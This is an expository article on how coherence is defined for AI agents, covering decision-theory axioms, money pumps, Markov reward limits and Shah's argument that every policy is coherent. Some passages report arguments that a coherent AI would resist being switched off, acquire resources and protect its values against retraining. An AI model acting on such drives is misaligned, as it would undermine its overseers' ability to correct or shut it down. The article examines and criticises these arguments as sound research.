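# Definitions of coherence for AI agents: states, trajectories and beliefs

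## What coherence means and how it is used to argue that AI will pursue goals

In decision theory, an agent (a person, firm or machine) is coherent when a single scale of value could account for all of its preferences or choices. Coherence does not depend on good taste or good morals. An agent that wants only to win at chess can be perfectly coherent, and a kind agent is incoherent if its wishes contradict each other.

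Since 2007, some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have argued that a sufficiently capable AI will be coherent, that a coherent AI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, and that an expected utility maximiser will pursue goals, protect itself and gather resources, whatever its makers intended. If the argument works, we can predict how machines will behave before anyone has built them, knowing very little about their design. Whether it works depends largely on what "coherent" means. The word has an exact meaning for a single choice, but several competing meanings for an agent that acts over time.

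### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

The exact meaning of coherence goes back to a theory published in 1944 by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The theory starts from outcomes, which are whatever the agent has preferences about. An agent strictly prefers outcome A to outcome B, written A ≻ B, if it would choose A when offered both. It is indifferent if it ranks the two as exactly equal and so may choose either. A ≽ B, meaning "A is at least as good as B", covers both cases. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales treats such preferences purely as dispositions to choose. That reading suits machines because it applies whether or not they want anything.

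Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory compares lotteries. A lottery is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes. In Bales's example, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with probability 0.2 of staying dry and 0.8 of getting wet. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns agents whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

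1. Completeness. For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Between an apple and a banana, the agent prefers one or ranks them exactly equal; it never finds them impossible to compare.
2. Transitivity. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries also prefers apples to cherries.
3. Continuity. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then some probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, give pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The same agent would give up a sure banana for a high enough chance of an apple, with a cherry as the consolation prize, and would keep the banana if the chance were low enough.
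4. Independence. If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers "apple on heads, cherry on tails" to "banana on heads, cherry on tails".

The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the result for a finite set of outcomes Ω. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a utility function u, giving each outcome ω a number, such that for any lotteries L and M

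L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes in Ω. Each side of the inequality is an expected utility: the utility of every outcome, weighted by its probability and added up. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much as one temperature has different readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Replacing u by au + b, with a positive, changes no choice.

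To see where the numbers come from, give an apple utility 1 and a cherry utility 0. If the agent is indifferent between a sure banana and a lottery with a 60% chance of an apple and a 40% chance of a cherry, the banana's utility must be 0.6. An even chance of an apple or a cherry has an expected utility of only 0.5, so we can infer, without asking the agent, that it prefers the sure banana.

The theorem does not specify how an agent ranks the fruits or how it makes its choices. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but it need not store a utility function or calculate anything. The theorem also gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. To supply one, writers on AI point to what an agent can lose by violating them.

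### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana, and an apple to a cherry, and will pay one cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and a dollar, and it meets a trader who stocks all three fruits.

| Trade | Agent hands over | Agent receives | Agent then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | apple, 100 cents |
| 1 | apple and 1 cent | banana | banana, 99 cents |
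| 2 | banana and 1 cent | cherry | cherry, 98 cents |
| 3 | cherry and 1 cent | apple | apple, 97 cents |

The agent wanted to make every trade, and it now has the apple it started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds it has the apple and one cent. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign the banana a higher number than the apple, the cherry a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the cherry.

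The example assumes that the agent would rather keep its money. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an AI Impacts page by the researcher Katja Grace, justifies this assumption in a similar example by stipulating that money buys fruit and that the agent prefers any fruit to none. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky instead suggests that the cent can represent the time the agent wastes shuffling food around, which nobody else gains.

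Yudkowsky says such an agent follows a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated when some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Here the alternative is to keep the apple and walk away.

Cyclic preferences violate transitivity. Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of independence with a pair of choices adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

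To turn the contradiction into a loss, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that selects between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at the $1 million setting, and a coin toss will decide whether the person gets to play at all. Before the toss, the options are therefore a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million, and the person pays a cent to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin allows play, the $1 million becomes certain, and the person pays another cent to switch back. The person has then paid two cents to return to the original setting. If the coin doesn't allow play, the person has lost one cent.

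### The argument from coherence to goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro built an argument about AI on losses of this kind. Von Neumann and his successors had started from axioms that a rational person ought to accept. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that these were not enough by themselves, because an AI that developed in some complicated way might not obey them, though it would still suffer losses from violating them. He called the sources of these losses "vulnerabilities", meaning anything that uses up an agent's space, time, matter or free energy without any benefit from the agent's own point of view. The argument then claims that an agent without vulnerabilities must behave as an expected utility maximiser, so every incoherent agent follows some dominated strategy. Yudkowsky presents this as the common lesson of a large family of theorems,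 but *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any theorem establishes it.

The next step in the argument concerns what happens to wasteful behaviour under pressure. Omohundro described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival, flew at the bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring, but evolution repairs only the faults that circumstances have already exposed. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself could look for vulnerabilities that nobody had yet exploited. Omohundro (2008) put the conclusion in a section heading: "AIs will want to be rational". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, added the condition that the repair must not use too many resources.

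Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, also applies to machines that don't rewrite themselves. Its example is an agent that spends $150 on taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley, at $50 a leg. Programmers who notice the loss will want to fix the system, and a training process that rewards good results will tend to reinforce behaviour that skips the trip. Nobody needs to know decision theory for this to happen, because the pressure acts on particular losses and coherence is a by-product. Levine makes a similar argument about competition, which may over time favour agents that fit the model of a maximiser even if nobody designed them that way.

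It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must be able to detect the flaw, the realistic losses must be large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of loss must move it to change its preferences, and it must have the power to change them. An agent could fail the third condition by concluding that losing the money was good, since the loss was the sum of exchanges that were each good. Grace infers that some pressure towards coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter. *AI prediction case study 5* raises the same difficulty for Omohundro's version of the argument, noting that a theorem about exploitable agents does not directly imply that an AI will turn itself into a maximiser.

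Yudkowsky predicts only that advanced AI will look coherent to humans, because no agent with limited computing power can be coherent in everything. Such an agent may give a mathematical statement a low probability, yet give a higher one to the statement and a helpful lemma together, because the lemma helps it find a proof. This breaks the laws of probability, under which two claims together are never more likely than either one alone. But a flaw simple enough for people to foresee should be easy for the AI or its makers to remove. The Arbital page allows for exceptions, including flaws that do the agent no harm, systems that became powerful through sheer computation without improving themselves, and some better alternative to expected utility that humans have not discovered. It advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if the prediction proved wrong.

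The last step of the argument goes from maximising utility to pursuing goals and resources. Omohundro's example was a chess program whose utility function counts the games it will win. The program wins no more games once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power and energy would help it win, so it also has a reason to acquire them. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro named four "drives" that would arise under almost any utility function: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains that they arise because most goals require physical and computational resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes.

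Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that a careful choice of utility function could counteract. The theorem guarantees that some utility function exists but does not limit its content, so the argument that AI systems will protect themselves and acquire resources also needs an assumption about which utility functions they will have. A utility function that counts chess victories leads to the drives, but one that gives its highest value to sitting still does not obviously do so, and an agent that maximised it would be just as coherent.

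The meaning of "outcome" also changes between the steps. In the taxi example the outcomes are places, but Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, defines a rational agent's utility function over "the possible futures". If outcomes are whole futures, the traveller who circles the Bay may prefer a future full of taxi rides to the others, in which case the $150 bought what the traveller wanted.

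### Three gaps between the theorem and an acting agent

Bales names Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo among those who took up the argument after Omohundro and Yudkowsky. In 2019, Ngo distinguished three ways in which the agent in the theorem differs from an agent acting in the world.

The axioms constrain preferences at one moment. Suppose the owner of the apple wants a banana at nine o'clock, a cherry at ten and an apple again at eleven. The owner pays three cents and finishes with an apple, as in the money pump, but the preferences at each hour may satisfy all four axioms. Preferences also often change for good reasons. For example, someone who has just won a million dollars will probably value the next prize less. A definition that counts the three trades as incoherent needs a rule about how preferences at different times should relate to each other.

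The preferences in the theorem are also hypothetical. The axioms cover every pair of lotteries, and even three fruits allow infinitely many lotteries, nearly all of which no one will ever offer. An observer of a real agent sees only the choices that come up. In Yudkowsky's example, a hospital administrator takes every opportunity to save a life for less than $500,000 and turns down every one that costs more than $600,000, and no opportunities arise in between. These choices are consistent with a price of $510,000 per life, and also with $590,000. The theorem's utility function is unique given an agent's complete preferences, but a record of behaviour always reveals only a small part of them.

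Finally, the probabilities in the lotteries are given, whereas a real agent has to estimate how likely each result is and may estimate badly. Later theorists, whom Omohundro cites, extended the mathematics to subjective probabilities, such as people's estimates of each horse's chances in a race. An observer then has to work out both what the agent prefers and what it believes. Someone walking without an umbrella may not mind rain or may not expect it, and an observer can't tell which from the walk alone.

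### States, actions, policies and trajectories

Researchers commonly describe an agent over time with a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A state is a snapshot of the world at one moment. MDPs usually also include a numerical reward for each step, but the reward is best left out at first when the question is what the agent prefers.

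The fruit market can be modeled as a small MDP. Each state records the fruit in the agent's hand and the cents in its pocket, and the agent starts at (apple, 3). It acts three times, each time either keeping what it has or asking for a swap. With probability 0.9 the swap succeeds, which costs the agent one cent and moves it one place along the cycle from apple to banana to cherry and back to apple. Otherwise the trader has run out of the next fruit, and the state stays the same.

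A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, including situations that never arise. "Always ask for a swap" is a policy. It settles what the agent would do at (cherry, 3), although an agent that starts with an apple and three cents can never hold a cherry without having spent two of them. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions from start to end, such as

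(apple, 3), swap, (banana, 2), swap, (cherry, 1), swap, (apple, 0).

Under the policy of always asking, this trajectory has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Seven other trajectories, in which at least one swap fails, share the remaining 0.271. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a lottery over trajectories, which is how the theorem can apply to an agent that acts. In Levine's model, a utility maximiser likewise assigns a utility to each trajectory and selects the policy with the highest expected utility.

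However, the formalism also allows outcomes to be final states rather than trajectories. In the final state, the agent has an apple and no money. The trajectory also records that it held a banana and a cherry along the way. If the agent cares only about what it ends up holding, it has wasted three cents, but if it wanted to handle every fruit, the money was well spent.

If the agent cannot see the state directly, the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. For example, the trader might hand over the fruit in closed boxes with unreliable labels. The labels are the agent's observations, and the agent uses them to form beliefs about what the boxes contain. It starts from a prior, which is its set of probabilities before it has observed anything, and revises those probabilities as it sees more labels.

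### Three definitions and four tests

The three definitions in use fill the gaps differently. The definition by states counts an agent as coherent if values can be assigned to states so that each of its actions is the best available way to spend time in valuable states, regardless of the order of the visits or what came before. The definition by trajectories counts it as coherent if its choices fit some consistent set of preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are entire trajectories. The definition by beliefs counts it as coherent if, for some prior and some consistent set of preferences, it updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and always takes the action it believes to be best.

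The argument that AI will pursue goals requires four things of a definition of coherence. The first is that some behaviour must count as incoherent. Bales adds a premise to the argument, that describing an AI in terms of expected utility should help people predict what it will do. A definition that fits every possible course of action can't help them do that. Grace, following Shah, holds that the loosest form of coherence has this defect.

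A definition of coherence must also allow ordinary goals. Keeping a promise, finishing a piece of work in the right order and tasting each fruit once are all sensible things to want, so a definition that counts them as incoherent is wrong about the agents it is meant to describe. This requirement conflicts with the previous one, because a rule strict enough to rule out the fruit cycle may also rule out an agent that wants to taste each fruit once.

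Evidence must be able to settle whether an agent is coherent. An observer has a limited record of what the agent did, and perhaps some access to its internal workings. If the answer depends on choices the agent never faced, or on a prior the observer is free to invent, two people with the same record can reach opposite conclusions, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

The argument also needs a reason to expect AI to satisfy the definition. The proposed reasons are money pumps and the pressure of training, and these must favour the particular kind of coherence that the definition describes. For example, a trader can repeatedly take cents from an agent that has cyclic preferences about which fruit it holds and would rather keep its money. But an agent that enjoys the trading gets something it values for its money, so neither it nor the trader has a reason to stop.

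## Coherence as consistent preferences over states of the world

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gave the definition by states a first exact form. It treats every action as a choice between lotteries over states, and it has two conditions. The agent's choices must fit some set of preferences over these lotteries that satisfies the four axioms, and some utility function must satisfy the Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning in an MDP:

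U(s) = v(s) + max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) U(s′).

Here v(s) is the fixed value of being in state s, and the sum is the expected utility of the state that action a leads to. The utility of a state is its own value plus the expected utility of the best action. An agent is coherent if, for some choice of v, it has always taken the action with the highest expected utility. The equation has no term for the past, so two agents with the same values in the same state have the same best actions, whatever they did before.

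Ngo soon had doubts about this wording. The revised definition starts from the agent's preferences over states instead of its choices, and amounts to maximising the total of a reward that depends only on the state. An observer tests an agent against either version in much the same way, by looking for state values that make every observed action the best one available. Both versions assume an endless future in which later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Total reward can then be infinite, but comparing average reward per step avoids this.

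### A journey in a circle

Ngo's test case is the trip around the Bay at $50 a leg, this time from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley and back. Let F, J and B be the dollar values that the traveller places on a day in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley, and suppose each journey takes the traveller to the next day's city. Going round and round then yields an average of

(F + J + B)/3 − 50

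per day, whereas staying in the best city yields the largest of F, J and B. The average of three numbers never exceeds the largest of them, so the circle falls short by at least $50 a day whatever the values are. If they are $300, $200 and $100, the circle yields $150 a day and staying in the best city yields $300. If all three are $200, the circle still yields $150 and staying put yields $200.

An observer who sees a single circuit can be sure that one of the three taxi rides was a mistake, without knowing which. One of the cities must be at least as good as the other two, and the traveller paid $50 to leave it for somewhere no better. The definition therefore counts some behaviour as incoherent, which is the first requirement of the argument about AI.

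The verdict depends on several assumptions. Ngo states one of them, that the traveller could have stayed in one city. A courier who has to leave town every morning can do no better than alternate between the two best cities, and if all three are equally good, travelling in a circle is as good as any other route.

The traveller must also value money, or whatever the money stands for. But money is part of the state of the world. If each state includes a bank balance, the trip runs from (San Francisco, $1,000) through (San Jose, $950) and (Berkeley, $900) to (San Francisco, $850). If the traveller values these states at 1, 2, 3 and 4, every taxi ride is an improvement. No axiom rules out preferring to be poorer, or being indifferent to everything, so the observer needs to know from some other source that the traveller would rather have kept the $150.

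Finally, the traveller must return to the same state, apart from the money. After a tour of the Bay, the traveller is a little older and remembers the trip, so if such differences count, no state ever recurs.

### Goals that depend on the past

Ngo's more serious objection is that the definition rules out sensible goals. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No single state of the world contains enough information to settle whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or forged.

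Giving a value of 1 to every year in which someone reads the book describes a different goal from wanting an unbroken run of 1,000 years. A plan that is certain to produce exactly 999 years with a reader has a higher expected total than a plan with an even chance of producing 1,000 or 900 (999 against 950). An author who wants the unbroken run should still choose the second plan, because the first is certain to miss a year.

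Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in its entirety, and who would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. The present state can include the musician's memories, so a musician who valued only the present state would be just as satisfied with a false memory of playing the song as with having played it.

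Duties can also depend on the past. Whether someone ought to hand over $100 may depend on a promise made years ago, of which no record survives. Ngo thinks that people who judge actions by rules or by character are better described as caring about trajectories, and that almost everyone judges in these ways some of the time. The same problem affects a proposal for safer AI by Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, who suggested building AI as a collection of services, each with limits on its time and resources. A translation may look the same whether it took ten minutes or ten days, so it does not show whether the service kept to its limits. Engineers can add elapsed time and resource use to the state, which is a reasonable fix for simple limits. For the book or the promise, they would have to add the relevant history.

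A defender of the definition could reply that a state already contains its history. The basic laws of physics appear to be reversible, so the exact state of the universe may determine its whole past, including every reader of the book. Ngo answers that predictions about AI should not depend on such fine details of physics. Also, if every state contained its entire history, preferences over states would have all the problems of preferences over trajectories.

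### Tasks that no reward can express

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where machines learn by trial and error to collect reward, face a practical form of the same problem. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In most systems this number is a Markov reward, meaning that it depends only on the latest step.

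Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether Markov rewards can express every task. They imagined a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learner. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their rewards could depend on actions as well as states, which makes them more flexible than Ngo's state values. If these rewards can't express a task, state values can't express it in the same environment either.

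The central example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one of the states. The states are like two rooms that the agent visits in turn, each with a left lever and a right lever. Let x_L and x_R be the total rewards the agent would collect in room 1 by always pulling left or always pulling right there, and let y_L and y_R be the corresponding totals for room 2.

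| Lever in room 1 | Lever in room 2 | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | x_L + y_R | yes |
| right | left | x_R + y_L | yes |
| left | left | x_L + y_L | no |
| right | right | x_R + y_R | no |

The policy in the first row must score higher than the one in the third, so y_R must be greater than y_L. The policy in the second row must score higher than the one in the fourth, so y_L must be greater than y_R. No numbers satisfy both conditions. Abel and colleagues show that changing how the actions move the agent, or how heavily it discounts later rewards, does not remove the contradiction. Values that depend only on the rooms cannot distinguish the four policies at all, because every policy visits the same rooms in the same order and so receives the same total.

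Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and tasks that a reward could express became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient procedure that constructs a reward for a task or shows that none exists.

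Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. Values that explain an agent's behaviour in one environment may therefore fail to predict it in a new one, even if the agent is still doing the same task.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found three broad classes of tasks that Markov rewards can almost never express:

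- Tasks with several objectives, unless the overall aim is a fixed weighted sum of them. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the smaller of its stocks of food and water, and can add to one of them at each step. Its best choice depends on what it has already gathered.
- Tasks that call for caution about risk, such as preferring a reliable reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing.
- Tasks that concern what the agent could have done, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

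These results concern sets or rankings of policies. If the task is to follow one particular policy that picks a definite action in each state, a suitable reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives one, which is +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 whenever it takes any other. Under such a reward, a traveller who receives +1 for each taxi ride around the Bay is behaving optimally. The state-based definition can count the traveller's circular trip as incoherent only if values depend on states and never on actions.

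Skalse and Abate nevertheless judge a reward by how it ranks all policies. In a complex environment, training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Their standard is more useful for predicting what a trained AI will do, since its policy is likely to be imperfect.

Other ways of specifying goals avoid some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards made up of several numbers can characterise any set of deterministic policies, including the two acceptable ones in the lever task. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several that go beyond Markov reward. One is temporal logic, which has terms such as "always" and "until" and could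 state the author's goal directly.

### The axioms that lead from trajectories to rewards

The lever task does not require irrational preferences. An agent could assign a utility of 1 to every acceptable trajectory and 0 to every other, and its preferences over lotteries of trajectories would satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. To exclude such an agent, a theorist has to add another condition to the axioms.

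Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified what is missing. The four axioms alone give every history h a utility u(h). One can then define the reward for a new step t as the amount it adds, u(h followed by t) − u(h). This definition always works, but computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which the researchers call Temporal γ-Indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires

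u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where A and B are two possible futures, t·A is the step t followed by A, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. Putting the same step before two futures can weaken the agent's preference between them, or erase it, but can never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when their utilities take the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) discounts what follows.

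In the lever task, let A be pulling right in room 2 and B be pulling left there. The agent prefers A if it pulled left in room 1 and B if it pulled right. Its action in room 1 reverses its preference between A and B, which the fifth axiom forbids.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh arrange the possible extra axioms from weaker to stronger. Each one gives the utility of a trajectory a simpler form.

| Axiom added to the four | What it requires | Utility of a trajectory |
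|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | Any number, chosen separately for each trajectory |
| Memorylessness | The past never changes the ranking of possible futures | Each step adds a reward and multiplies the value of what follows |
| Additivity | The past never changes the strength of preferences between futures either | The sum of the rewards for each step |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting and final states matter | Value of the final state minus value of the starting state |

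Ngo's definition is a special case of additivity in which rewards depend on states alone. Under path-obliviousness, a trajectory that ends in the state where it began is worth exactly zero, so an agent that pays anything to follow it makes a net loss.

Abel and Ho illustrate the alternative with a runner preparing for a marathon who finds it rewarding to beat the previous day's time. If getting slower carries no penalty, the runner does best by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. If the penalty for getting slower equals the reward for getting faster, the two cancel over each cycle and the runner gains nothing by repeating it. Whether going in circles is a mistake therefore depends on how the agent values the steps, which the four basic axioms do not specify.

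Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. But prediction and comparison can require different information. Nobody needs to know about a forgotten promise to predict where the $100 will go, though the promise may matter a great deal to whether it should go there. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh themselves say that path-obliviousness suits chess and tennis, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics or diving, where the judges score the whole performance, so it is not irrational for a gymnast to care about the routine as well as the landing.

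The usual fix is to include more of the past in the state. If a light in room 2 shows which lever the agent pulled in room 1, an ordinary reward can express the lever task. However, each addition also allows more behaviour to count as coherent. Once the state records everything that has happened, the traveller can prefer being in San Francisco after a trip through San Jose and Berkeley to being there without having left, so travelling in a circle counts as coherent again.

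### Preferences that change over time

Travelling in a circle also doesn't prove that the traveller is incoherent if their preferences changed on the way, so that each taxi took them where they wanted to be at the time. The state-based definition rules out this explanation by requiring fixed values, but Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function. An agent might choose to change its utility function, as in AI researcher Nate Soares's example about wanting to become a rock star, or be forced to by blackmail or brain damage.

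Ngo still expects a very capable AI to keep its values stable, because the more an agent can achieve, the more reason it has to protect its current values. An agent with no power over the world loses nothing if its utility function changes, because it could not have acted on the old one. An agent with complete power can already bring about the outcome it likes best, so changing its utility function cannot improve the outcome by its current standards and may make it worse. This argument is plausible for an AI that controls its own design, but less so for one that its developers are still retraining.

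Another reply is that an agent with changing preferences could bargain with its future self. The owner of the apple wants a banana at nine o'clock, a cherry at ten and an apple at eleven. Suppose the owner will eat whatever fruit is left at the end of the morning, and cares at every hour only about that meal and the money. Without an agreement, the owner pays for three swaps and eats the original apple, three cents poorer. Keeping the apple from the start would have been better according to the owner's preferences at all three hours. An owner who foresaw the changes could settle on that plan at nine, and would then behave like an agent with a single set of preferences.

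The bargain gives an agent whose tastes keep changing a reason to act consistently, but only if the agent can predict what it will want later and its later self honours an agreement made before it had its new preferences. If the owner instead cares at each hour about the fruit in hand during that hour, then the owner got something for each of the three cents and has nothing to bargain over. Keeping an old agreement also means caring about the past. The state-based definition cannot represent this, or the keeping of any other promise, unless some record of the agreement survives in the present state.

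### The missing premise

Restricting preferences to states can lead to a nontrivial theorem. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent whose actions have deterministic results and whose utility depends only on the final state. Suppose the agent could move from any state to any other at every step, but its policy is to stay where it starts. If this policy is optimal, states A and B must be equally good, because the agent passes up B when it starts in A and passes up A when it starts in B. The same holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only if all final states are equally good. The theorem identifies every policy for which this is true, and its proof doesn't use a trader or a money pump.

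The result assumes that nothing before the end has value. If the agent can also receive rewards along the way, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards. The post defends the restriction by arguing that coherence concerns utility over particular things, usually ones far away in time or space, and that an AI that carries out long-term plans must behave approximately like a maximiser of utility over those things. A commenter agreed that such a maximiser could be dangerous, but asked why we should expect a superintelligence to be one.

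The axioms do not supply that reason, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any kind of outcome, whether cities, final states or entire lives. Ngo notes that no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility function to range over states instead of trajectories, and knew of no compelling argument that advanced AI would be coherent in the narrower sense. Such an argument would have to rest on something other than these theorems, perhaps the way people train AI systems to produce results. An AI that wants to keep its promises, or to play a song from beginning to end, can satisfy all four axioms without having consistent preferences over states.

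## Coherence as consistent preferences over whole trajectories

Someone who wants to keep a promise or play a whole song cares about how events unfold, and values for single states cannot capture that. The definition by trajectories lets the agent have preferences about the entire course of events. Ngo states it in its broadest form in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, where an outcome is one complete way for the universe to play out from beginning to end. An agent is coherent if its preferences over lotteries of these outcomes satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. The theorem then gives every trajectory τ a utility u(τ), and the agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

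Σ P(τ | π) u(τ),

where P(τ | π) is the probability that policy π produces trajectory τ, and the sum runs over all trajectories. The utilities need not come from adding up the values of states or steps.

Some theorists define outcomes more narrowly, as the agent's own history of actions and observations. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the most general choice, because an agent has no other information about what happened. Bowling and colleagues also use such histories, and their results cover both the agent's own goals and the goals an outside observer has for it. The two kinds of outcome differ for an author who wants readers in a thousand years, since the author will never observe those readers. The difference does not affect the arguments below, because both kinds record every action the agent takes.

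The goals that defeat the state-based definition all have suitable utility functions over trajectories:

| Goal | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|
| A book with at least one reader every year for 1,000 years | 1 if the run is unbroken, otherwise 0 |
| Playing a song in its entirety | 1 if the musician really plays every note in order, otherwise 0 |
| Keeping a promise to pay $100 | 0 if the agent makes the promise and breaks it, otherwise 1 |
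| Pulling the left lever in one room and the right lever in the other | 1 if the two pulls differ, otherwise 0 |
| Having enough of both food and water | The smaller of the two final stocks |
| Caution about risk | The square root of the total reward |
| Always being able to return to the start | 1 if every state visited has a route back, otherwise 0 |

With the first of these functions, the plan that is certain to miss a year has an expected utility of 0 and the plan with an even chance of an unbroken run has 0.5, so the author now prefers the plan with the even chance. The cautious agent prefers a reliable reward of 5 (√5 is about 2.24) to an even chance of 11 or nothing (half of √11 is about 1.66). Hibbard adds that a utility function over histories can express moral rules. If it depends on how many rules the agent breaks and how serious they are, it also determines what to do when every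 option breaks a rule.

A single, fixed utility function over trajectories can represent changing tastes. The apple's owner has a different favourite fruit every hour, so the function can give a trajectory one point for each hour the owner has that hour's favourite. But such a function can just as easily rank the traveller's circle around the Bay above other trajectories.

### Why every policy is coherent

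Ngo notes that no record of choices can count against an agent under this definition, because some utility function gives the highest value to exactly those trajectories in which the agent made those choices. One might hope to learn more from the agent's whole policy. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah showed that this doesn't help. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, takes any policy and defines

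U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a trajectory is the total of U over its steps.

Suppose an agent in the fruit market acts three times, and each time either keeps its fruit (K) or swaps it (S). If every swap succeeds, there are eight trajectories, one for each sequence of three actions. A policy must give an action after seven different histories: the empty history at the start, two histories of one action and four histories of two actions. Seven coin tosses might produce this policy:

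- At the start, swap.
- After K, swap. After S, keep.
- After KK, keep. After KS, swap. After SK, swap. After SS, keep.

An agent that follows the policy will swap, keep and swap. The table shows how Shah's function scores every trajectory. The last column uses a variant in which the agent earns nothing more after it first departs from the policy.

| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Total if earning stops at the first deviation |
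|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KKK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| KKS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KSK | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| KSS | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| SKK | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| SKS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| SSK | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SSS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The policy's own trajectory, SKS, has the highest total. The policy is also the best one after every other history. For example, if the agent started with K, the most it could still get would be 2, by swapping twice as the policy prescribes. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and the same method produces a different set of utilities for each.

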